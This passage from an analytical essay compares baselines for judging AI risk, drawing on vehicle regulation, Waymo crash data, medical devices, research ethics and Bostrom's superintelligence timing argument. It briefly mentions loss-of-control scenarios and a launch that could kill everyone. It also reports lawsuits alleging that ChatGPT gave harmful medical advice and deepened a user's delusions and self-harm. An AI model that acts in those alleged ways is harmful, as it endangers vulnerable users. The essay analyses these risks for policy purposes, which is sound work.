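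The government published draft principles in a June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Official law reformers had earlier offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The draft adopts the careful and competent driver, which it describes as a higher standard than the average driver. Some respondents to earlier consultations had wanted an even higher standard, but industry replied that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it.

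The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Small trials produce too few crashes to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash statistics arrive only after ministers have decided whether to authorise the vehicle. Ministers would instead look for behaviours that people associate with good driving, such as smooth control, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic law. They expect a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver to be as safe as one, but software can drive flawlessly for months and then fail in a situation that any careful person would handle.

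Under the draft, any human data that a company uses should represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Mileage figures for this group are missing. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

The first global rules for fully driverless systems require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The main text, Regulation 185, is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) received it for formal notification on 28 July, and it will count as adopted after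 six months unless countries object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, leaves more to national law. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Canada, for example, must implement the framework through its own regulations.

The UN standard is general, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that mentions two approaches. One looks at behaviours, as Britain's own draft does, and the other uses a reference driver, which is a mathematical model of a person. In Regulation 157, an earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk when another car cuts in, then another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver could have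 avoided the crash, the automated car must avoid it too. Under further draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs lists, neither approach is presumed better, so two companies could meet the same standard by comparing their cars with quite different careful drivers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. As adopted, it gives an indicative limit of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing road vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

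At an average speed of 50 km/h, the EU figure equals 2 deaths per billion kilometres, half the rate of the invented country's careful drivers. At 25 km/h, it equals 4. A slow city shuttle could therefore cause twice as many deaths per kilometre as a car travelling twice as fast and still meet the limit.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence on driverless cars. The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It takes Waymo's crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and builds a human baseline from police records and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo had significantly lower rates of all three outcomes compared: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an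 airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

The choice of outcomes matters because robotaxi companies have had to report even slight scrapes, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported. Counting every reported contact would make robotaxis look far worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues instead read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. They then calculated the rate of such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars alone.

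| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87–99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% (76–98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | All crashes a person would report | 68% (60–75%) |
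| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, without using mileage, but its results support the same conclusion. Because several methods agree, it is hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the city streets they use.

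The size of the improvement is less certain, because it depends on how researchers match the roads. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues use only police-reported crashes and average over the whole urban area, while Waymo adds an estimate for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Waymo also counts more minor injuries in its own cars' crashes, so the final results differ less than the baselines do, with a 90% reduction by Waymo's method and about 76% by that of Teoh and colleagues.

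Small samples hide some differences. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. With data from more miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes. The results also don't cover other robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) objects that most of these companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

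Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars prevent them. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 22 fatal crash involvements per billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to about 6. Even a count of 2 would not be conclusive, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 2 or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too low to test deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries, where it has had about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, so this is good indirect evidence that the cars also prevent deaths.

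### Medical devices and clinicians

US law judges most AI medical devices against a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. To reach the market through this route, called 510(k), the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

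The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back decades. Small increases in risk can then add up. If each generation were 5% riskier than its predicate, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the tenth generation would be 63% riskier than the original, even though every manufacturer had shown apparent equivalence. GAMAB is less exposed to this drift if engineers compare new systems with the best current one, whereas a device manufacturer can choose a convenient predicate.

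Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such family tree for a metal hip implant that its manufacturer recalled in 2010 because it failed too often. The tree contained 95 devices and went back more than five decades. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) studied AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that over a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next, so a program that detects a disease may owe its clearance partly to one that only processed images. Comparing each new device to a fixed, well-tested one, rather than to the latest device in the tree, would stop the drift.

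A randomised trial can compare the AI directly with current practice. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan first, and most low-scoring scans went to a single radiologist. The trial compared rates of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. The final results (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

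Before the trial, the researchers decided to treat the AI as no worse if this interval stayed below 1.20, and it did. The interval includes 1, so they could not show that the AI was better. But radiologists did 44% fewer readings, a large benefit if safety is unchanged. This result is for the system that the AI replaced in Sweden. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each scan, so the same AI would replace a different system and might save no readings.

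### When nobody knows the right answer

The Swedish researchers could wait to see which women developed cancer, but in many jobs the right answer never becomes known. When officials choose among bids for a public contract, for example, nobody finds out how the losing bidders would have performed. Chen and colleagues designed a method called MARIA (2025) for these cases. It estimates the difference in risk between the AI and the person or system it would replace, without measuring the absolute risk of either. The method uses three kinds of evidence. *Predictability* covers how stable and consistent each system's decisions are. *Capability* covers how well each performs on measurable qualities, such as fairness and speed. *Interaction dominance* covers which system prevails when the two interact.

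*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to contract bids, using 200 synthetic cases to compare pairs of human evaluators with pairs made up of an AI and a human. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI, and the paper concludes that the new system was no worse and slightly better. But if each case counts once, 0.2 points is less than half a case, so "slightly better" is too strong.

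MARIA can reveal that a new system is erratic, but not that all the evaluators share an error. Suppose two evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree in 10% of cases. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 5%. If an AI cuts disagreement to 2%, that minimum falls to 1%, but the true error rate could still be 30% if both evaluators make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when a person sees the AI's verdict first and tends to go along with it. MARIA is therefore most convincing when the incumbent is known to work well and the AI fails in similar ways.

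### No incumbent, or far more use

Sometimes an AI does not replace any person or system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes this about scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. GAMAB cannot be applied to those scenarios because there is no equivalent system to compare the AI with.

More often the incumbent differs from one user to the next. A medical chatbot replaces a doctor for some people, a web search for others and no advice at all for the rest. A company that compares its chatbot only with doctors, or only with web searches, can make the same product look dangerous or safe. The sound approach is to ask what each group would otherwise have done:

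change in harm = (replaced uses × change in risk per use) + (new uses × change in risk from going without)

Suppose doctors give 1 million consultations a year and 1 in 1,000 causes serious harm. A chatbot halves that rate, takes over all the consultations and attracts another 9 million. Serious harm among the original patients falls from 1,000 cases to 500. If the new users had only minor complaints that would have cleared up anyway, the chatbot seriously harms 4,500 of them, and total harm rises fivefold. But if going without advice would have seriously harmed 1 in 500 of the new users, the same chatbot, with the same rate of harm per consultation, cuts the cases among them from 18,000 to 4,500, a far larger benefit than the 500 cases it prevents among the original patients.

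Robotaxis raise the same problem. Waymo argues that total crashes would rise only if its service increased overall driving by more than 80%, because its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes. This arithmetic is wrong and understates Waymo's case. A car with 80% fewer crashes per mile can drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before crashes return to the old level. With the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, it can drive about three.

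That allowance applies only to miles that replace human driving. A mile that replaces no other trip adds all of its risk, and robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, and Streetsblog also cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. By that estimate, a robotaxi would need a death rate 90% below that of ordinary driving to be as safe for those passengers as the bus or train.

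## Each person's own prior risk

A country's total risk can fall while the risk to its careful drivers rises, as in the automated-car example. The individual-relative baseline shows that increase because it sets R0 for each person at the risk that person would face without the AI system.

People have drawn two different rules from this baseline. The *no-worse-off rule* forbids a deployment that raises anyone's total risk. The *matched-risk rule* lets a deployer expose each person to as much new risk as that person already faces, so people in greater danger may be exposed to more. For a person i:

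no-worse-off: R1(i) − R0(i) ≤ 0

matched-risk: new risk to i ≤ R0(i)

Suppose an office worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, a miner has a 10 in 10,000 chance, and an AI product would add 5 in 10,000 to either person's annual risk. The no-worse-off rule forbids giving the product to either of them. The matched-risk rule forbids giving it to the office worker but allows giving it to the miner, whose total risk would rise by half.

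The conflict disappears if the new danger replaces the old one. If the miner leaves the mine to work beside an equally dangerous robot, the total risk stays at 10 in 10,000 and the robot passes both tests.

The argument for the no-worse-off rule is that people are separate. A patient who has a painful operation for better health later bears the pain and also gets the benefit. But when everyone in the invented country switches to the automated car, careful drivers bear the extra deaths while dangerous drivers get the benefit. The rule applies to people's risks before the outcomes are known, so it allows a vaccine that kills a few people if it lowers everyone's chance of dying. It would still rule out a change that raised one person's yearly risk by one in a billion, however many lives the change saved, so in practice it needs to allow a small increase in risk.

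The matched-risk rule is appealing because of cases like that of a dying patient. Someone with a 90% chance of dying within a year may reasonably take an experimental drug that kills 10% of patients outright, if it cuts the overall chance of death to 70%. A healthy person would be foolish to take it. But the no-worse-off rule also allows the patient to take the drug, because it lowers their total risk. Unlike that rule, the matched-risk rule would also allow giving the same patient an equally dangerous drug that could only help other people, which few would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* makes the same distinction between risks that are justified by a patient's own possible benefit and "net" risks, which are not.

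### Whose daily life?

Medical researchers have argued about net risks for decades, mostly over children. A researcher may want blood from a healthy child to study a disease the child doesn't have. The child gains nothing and can't give informed consent, so regulators limit the risk.

US rules call the basic limit *minimal risk*. They define it as risk no greater than people meet "ordinarily" in daily life or in routine medical examinations. A study that stays within the limit may qualify for a faster review and sometimes for a waiver of consent, as Lo explains in *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk"?*

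The definition doesn't specify whose daily life it means. According to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the national commission that first proposed the standard referred to "healthy children". The final rule omitted those words and let each institution's review board decide how much risk was acceptable.

Under the *uniform reading*, the limit is the same for everybody and is based on the daily life of one group, usually healthy children or the general population. Under the *relative reading*, the limit is based on the daily lives of the people in the study. The relative reading is the matched-risk rule applied to research.

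Critics of the relative reading, including the bioethicists Loretta Kopelman and Seema Shah, object that it lets researchers expose children in dangerous places to more risk. Suppose a child in a quiet town has a one in a million chance of dying on any given day, and a child in a war zone has a one in 10,000 chance. Under the relative reading, a researcher could impose 100 times as much risk on the child in the war zone, for a study that might only benefit children elsewhere. Lo applies the objection to illness and poverty too, and concludes that people who already face greater risks "need more protection, not less". South Africa's Medical Research Council has adopted a version of the uniform reading for this reason. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* reports that the council limits the standard to the risks of daily life in "a stable society".

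Jeremy Snyder, Cari Miller and Glenda Gray argued for the relative reading in 2011, using the example of HIV prevention trials among South African adolescents. Early vaccine trials can enrol healthy adolescents at low risk of infection, but later ones need participants at higher risk, as *Enrolling adolescents in HIV vaccine trials* describes. Among people who are rarely exposed to the virus, researchers would see too few infections to tell whether the vaccine worked. A limit based on the risks that safer people face might block trials in the communities that most need a vaccine.

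That is a good reason to run the trials there, but it depends on the benefit that the participants or their neighbours may receive. The participants' high prior risk is not itself a reason to accept more. If the same vaccine were intended only for sale abroad, their prior risk would be just as high, but the argument would no longer hold.

US rules allow the relative reading to a small extent. *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* describes a category of research slightly above minimal risk, in which reviewers may consider whether a procedure is commensurate with the child's own situation. A child with leukaemia who has already had several lumbar punctures knows what another one involves, so it may be less frightening than it would be for a healthy child, though familiarity doesn't make the procedure any safer.

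Binik and Weijer (2014), in *Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered*, argued that the labels "uniform" and "relative" had confused the debate because neither picks out a single group of children. They thought bioethicists should ask directly whether the limit should refer to healthy children or to the research subjects. In a separate article the same year, Binik rejected both answers and proposed basing the limit on children who are "not unduly burdened", meaning those who fare well in several respects, including health, relationships, play, bodily integrity and happiness. Health alone isn't enough, since a healthy child may suffer constant bullying or abuse, and those dangers shouldn't raise the limit.

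This change replaces the individual baseline with a population baseline drawn from people who live well, much like the repaired version of background risk that uses the lowest death rate of any age group.

### Why ordinary danger should set a limit

Even after choosing the right children, we still need to explain why their everyday risks should matter to a researcher. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) compared the daily-life limit with three rivals. According to Binik, a good limit has to cover children of all ages, fit common beliefs about how to treat them, and rest on reasons that aren't arbitrary.

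An alternative baseline is the risk of a routine medical check-up. Reviewers know this risk well, but a check-up benefits the child, so it is an odd standard for procedures that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the limit would tighten whenever medicine became safer, which would rule out studies that are acceptable today.

David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, prefers the risks of charitable activities, such as collecting donations or planting crops for a community project, as the baseline for research on children, because charity, like research, aims to help strangers. Binik objects that society also lets children take risks for other good causes, and that babies don't do charity work. The charity Habitat for Humanity has no activities for children under five, so this standard would provide no risk limit for research on infants.

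Terrence Ackerman proposed setting the limit at the risk to which parents may properly expose a child for moral education, such as a cut while washing the dishes. Parents disagree too much about such risks for this to give a usable limit. Binik's example is John Stuart Mill, whose father started him on Greek at three. Mill blamed this training for a severe depression at twenty, but he also became one of the most influential philosophers of his time.

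The usual defence of using daily life as the limit is *risk replacement*. A child who spends an hour in a clinic isn't spending it on a bicycle, so if the clinic is no more dangerous than the bicycle, the study adds no risk. The matched-risk rule would never make anyone worse off if study risks always replaced daily ones, but often they add to them. An experimental drug may still be in the child's body when the child goes cycling the next day, so the child bears both risks at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a family that drives to the clinic and only postpones its drive to the shops, which doubles the risk from car trips. It also points out the awkward implication that investigators who took replacement seriously would have to find out what each child would otherwise be doing, and enrol only those who would face at least as much danger.

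Another defence is that people find everyday risks acceptable. Wendler and colleagues estimated those risks from accident statistics and found that a car trip was the ordinary activity most likely to kill a healthy child, with a chance of death well below one in a million. Most parents accept that risk without ever having looked up the figure. Wendler argues that people ignore such risks partly because they are familiar and feel under control. That explains the attitude, but it doesn't justify a researcher imposing the same risk on someone else's child.

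Binik replies that parents don't need the figure to decide whether to drive. They ask whether the family needs groceries, and they would rarely stay home if they learned that car travel was twice as dangerous as they had thought. On this view, people accept everyday risks because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and a meaningful life, and a community can accept similar risks for research.

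This explains why the car trip is acceptable, but not why an equal risk from another source should be. The trade-off depends on what the activity is worth. A drive to school and a pointless experiment might carry the same chance of death, but only the drive has a benefit that could justify it. Binik treats the limit as one of several requirements, and researchers must separately show that a study is valuable. An AI developer who borrowed the limit without that other requirement would have a baseline that ignores benefits, as background risk does.

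### Drivers and patients

The no-worse-off rule clearly permits the automated car for dangerous drivers but not for careful drivers, whose risk would rise by half. In the invented country, this also saves more lives than a universal switch. If only the dangerous drivers switch, 270 of them and 300 careful drivers die each year, for a total of 570 deaths instead of 720.

A company would have to sort the drivers by risk, though, and it could not rely on their own estimates. The House of Ethics' *AIs and the principle of proportionate benefits* points out that experienced drivers tend to think their own risk is close to zero, and some of them are overconfident. A device that records speed and braking would be more reliable, but it would reduce the driver's privacy.

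Dangerous drivers die at a rate of 20 per billion kilometres, so the matched-risk rule would let a company sell them a car with a rate of 19 while it sold everyone else one with a rate of 6. The no-worse-off rule would also allow the sale, because the buyers would be slightly safer than before. The sale seems wrong because a much better car exists. In research ethics, a treatment poses *relative net risk* when it is worth its risks but is less favourable than an available alternative. A deployer who relies on a person's high prior risk should therefore also have to show that nothing safer was reasonably available.

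The same condition matters for medical chatbots. Suppose that an illness seriously harms 5% of people who get no advice, 3% of those who follow a chatbot and 1% of those who see a doctor. The chatbot lowers the risk for a patient who cannot see a doctor but triples it for one who would have seen a doctor. It would be wrong to withhold the chatbot from the first patient because it raises the second patient's risk. Yet a company could use the first patient's bad situation as an excuse for leaving the rate at 3% when a modest effort would cut it to 2%. The war-zone objection applies only weakly to the chatbot as it stands, because the first patient benefits, but it applies fully to the avoidable part of the risk.

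Companies can also be mistaken about a user's prior risk. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested the claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). If it is right, the relevant baseline for Wan was the risk of epilepsy under treatment, which is lower than the risk of untreated epilepsy. A Florida pastor similarly claims that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

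### Users in crisis

People at risk of suicide are the hardest case for a baseline set by each person's own prior risk, because their prior risk is high and a conversation might raise or lower it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some users in both groups. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

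These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many of them it harmed or helped. Any population of 800 million includes many people with suicidal thoughts, and nobody has a good estimate of how they would have fared without the chatbot.

A limit set as a percentage of each person's prior risk would be a bad one, because it would allow the largest absolute increases for the people already at highest risk. Suppose that a chatbot raises everyone's risk of suicide by 10%. For a user whose yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, that adds 1 in 100,000. For a user whose yearly risk is 1 in 100, it adds 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times as much.

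OpenAI's published policy, by contrast, gives more protection to users at greater risk. In September 2025 it began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October it reported that an updated model complied with its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Compliance is also a matter of judgment, and the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

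Families of users who died argue that OpenAI did far too little. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits, including one over the death of the teenager Adam Raine (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. Florida also sued in June, followed by eight other US states in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents.

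The plaintiffs' prior risks differ widely. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the plaintiff already had bipolar disorder and says the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions. The Lebanese case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family had seen no cause for worry. His father alleges that conversations about Stoic philosophy turned dark over time. If so, checking Habib's vulnerability when he signed up would have found nothing, because the danger developed while he was using the product.

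Under the long-standing "eggshell skull" rule, courts hold a wrongdoer liable for the full injury even when the victim was unusually easy to hurt. Someone who carelessly knocks over a person with a very thin skull has to pay for the fracture, even if most people would only have had a bruise. By the same reasoning, a company that had wronged a suicidal user could not escape liability by showing that the same conversation would have left most users unharmed.

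The eggshell rule applies only after a court has found that the defendant did something wrong and that the wrong caused the injury, and causation is often hard to prove in cases of suicide. Courts also tend to leave out of the damages any harm that the victim's condition would have caused anyway. The law therefore uses an individual baseline to work out how much a wrongdoer owes, but doesn't let a victim's frailty excuse the wrong.

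Whether a company did wrong depends partly on what it knew. In a federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI's own estimates make it hard for the company to deny that it knew by October 2025 that many of its users were in crisis.

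### What a deployer would have to know

To apply the no-worse-off rule exactly, a company would need to know each user's risk without the product and with it. The risk with it is especially hard to find, since no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might endanger them. In practice, companies look for signs of vulnerability and change the product when they find them.

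Detection is unreliable when a condition is rare. Take 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million show signs of suicidal intent, and suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1.14 million people and misses 60,000, but it also wrongly flags about 8 million, so only about one flag in eight is right. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases.

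How much the mistakes matter depends on what the company does next. Switching 8 million people to a more careful model would be a minor nuisance. Calling the police or a parent about 8 million people who are not in danger would be a disaster, and fear of such a call might keep people who are in danger from writing honestly. The response should therefore be milder when the evidence is weaker.

Finding the 0.15% also reduces everyone's privacy, because a company has to scan the conversations of the other 99.85% too. The results amount to a list of people with suspected mental illness, and such records can be disclosed lawfully. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, who said he was stalking her and had recently left a mental health facility, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge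 Says*. The order may well have been right, since she feared for her safety, but it means users can't count on such conversations staying private.

Children raise the same difficulty. The states suing OpenAI complain that it collected children's data without proper consent and didn't do enough to find out which users were children. Both complaints may be justified, but checking ages properly usually means collecting more data about everyone, including adults.

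A company can avoid much of this by making the product safe enough for the most vulnerable people likely to use it, and giving everyone the same version. It then needs to know that such people are among its users, but not who they are. The drawback is that the product is more restricted for others, such as a novelist writing about a suicidal character. Another partial solution is to let users name a trusted contact, as OpenAI has planned. This way the company doesn't have to guess anyone's mental state, although the people who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one.

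### When everyone is dying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much more ambitious argument, treating the whole human population as the dying patient. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

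The basic calculation is short. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If all goes well with it, they face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life than never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

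That holds for any x below about 97%.

Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The rest comes from the baseline, which is never launching. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for waiting while researchers make the technology safer, a delay of months or a few years is often best. Changing the baseline to waiting has a large effect. The next table assumes that ten years of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, and that people who live to see a successful launch can still expect 1,400 more years. It gives the highest risk at which launching immediately would still give each person a longer expected life than waiting.

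| Person | Yearly chance of dying without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk of launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 5% |
| Average person | 2.5% | 25% |
| Seriously ill person | 10% | 65% |

At a risk of 20%, the ill person and the average person should want to launch immediately, and the 20-year-old should want to wait. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict. He writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner. He also says that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

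The surgical analogy is weakest on choice. A heart patient can refuse an operation, even if another patient decides to have one. A launch of superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, including the 20-year-olds who would do better to wait and anyone who doesn't want to live for centuries. The no-worse-off rule would block a launch at 20% risk because the young would be worse off, but it would also block a delay because the ill would be worse off. When every option makes someone worse off than another option would, the rule can't settle the choice unless one option is first picked as the baseline.

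The argument also leaves out later generations, because Bostrom deliberately adopts a "person-affecting" view that considers only people who already exist. He warns that other factors matter to an overall judgment. The omission matters a great deal because the heart patient's death leaves the rest of humanity alive, whereas a failed launch would prevent every later life, which on Kent's figures could mean 10 million times as many people as are alive now. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

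A defender can reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who won't be born for centuries, and that it would be odd to start by asking today's sick to die for them. This is a serious reply to proposals to delay superintelligence for a very long time. It is less persuasive against a delay of a few years, because most people alive today would survive the wait and face a safer launch. An individual-relative baseline can include those people but not anyone who doesn't yet exist, since they have no prior risk to measure from.

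## Risks that society already permits

A regulator who can't find out each person's prior risk can look instead at what the law already allows. Most countries let adults drive, ride motorcycles and drink alcohol, although all three kill people every year. The argument from socially permitted risk is that an AI system deserves the same treatment if it is no more dangerous:

1. Society permits an activity A, which carries a risk of size r.
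2. The AI system's risk is no greater than r.
3. Society should treat like cases alike.
4. So society should permit the AI system.

The risk of an activity that society already permits is used as the limit on how much risk an AI deployment may add. The added risk is the risk with the deployment minus the baseline risk without it. This baseline is usually zero, because the AI doesn't replace the permitted activity.

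The argument is strongest when it appeals to both consistency and democracy. A government that allows motorcycles but bans a safer household robot owes the robot's buyers an explanation, and the novelty of robots is a weak one. The inconsistency may also lead to more deaths, if the money spent removing a tiny risk from robots could have saved more lives on the roads. Voters, legislators and courts have argued about road safety for more than a century, which gives the balance they reached an authority that a risk figure a company chooses for itself lacks.

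### Reading preferences from accident records

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed risk limits for nuclear power, gave the argument its best-known evidence in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He held that society reaches acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its harms by trial, error and correction. If he was right, accident records show which risks people find acceptable without anyone having to ask them. This is the method of *revealed preferences*.

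Starr estimated the deaths caused by various activities and the monetary value of their benefits, and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote the main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. The public also seemed to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

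For AI, this would mean separate limits for voluntary and involuntary exposure. If a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million is acceptable from an AI system that controls the local chemical plant, then 1 in 100,000 would be acceptable from a companion chatbot that adults choose to use. Many systems would be hard to classify. For example, a patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans has chosen the hospital but not the AI.

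Starr's numbers depend heavily on how the curves are fitted and which points are included. Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his data and found that acceptable voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit allowed about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve rested on only four points. One of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, and Starr had placed it arbitrarily. Without that point, the power for involuntary risk was about six, so doubling the benefit allowed about 64 times the risk. The new voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so a constant ratio of 1,000 between the two kinds of risk looks speculative.

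Starr's estimates of benefits were uncertain too. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, based on what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that utility companies' output suggested at most $100. Under the cubic rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. The benefits of a chatbot are no easier to price. It is plausible that people tolerate more danger when they can choose and control it, as Otway and Cohen accepted, but Starr's data are not enough to set a limit for AI on that basis.

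Trial and error also takes time. A car model stays on the road for years while its crash record builds up, but a company may replace a chatbot within months. Trial and error cannot correct a mistake that causes human extinction.

### Risks that people impose on one another

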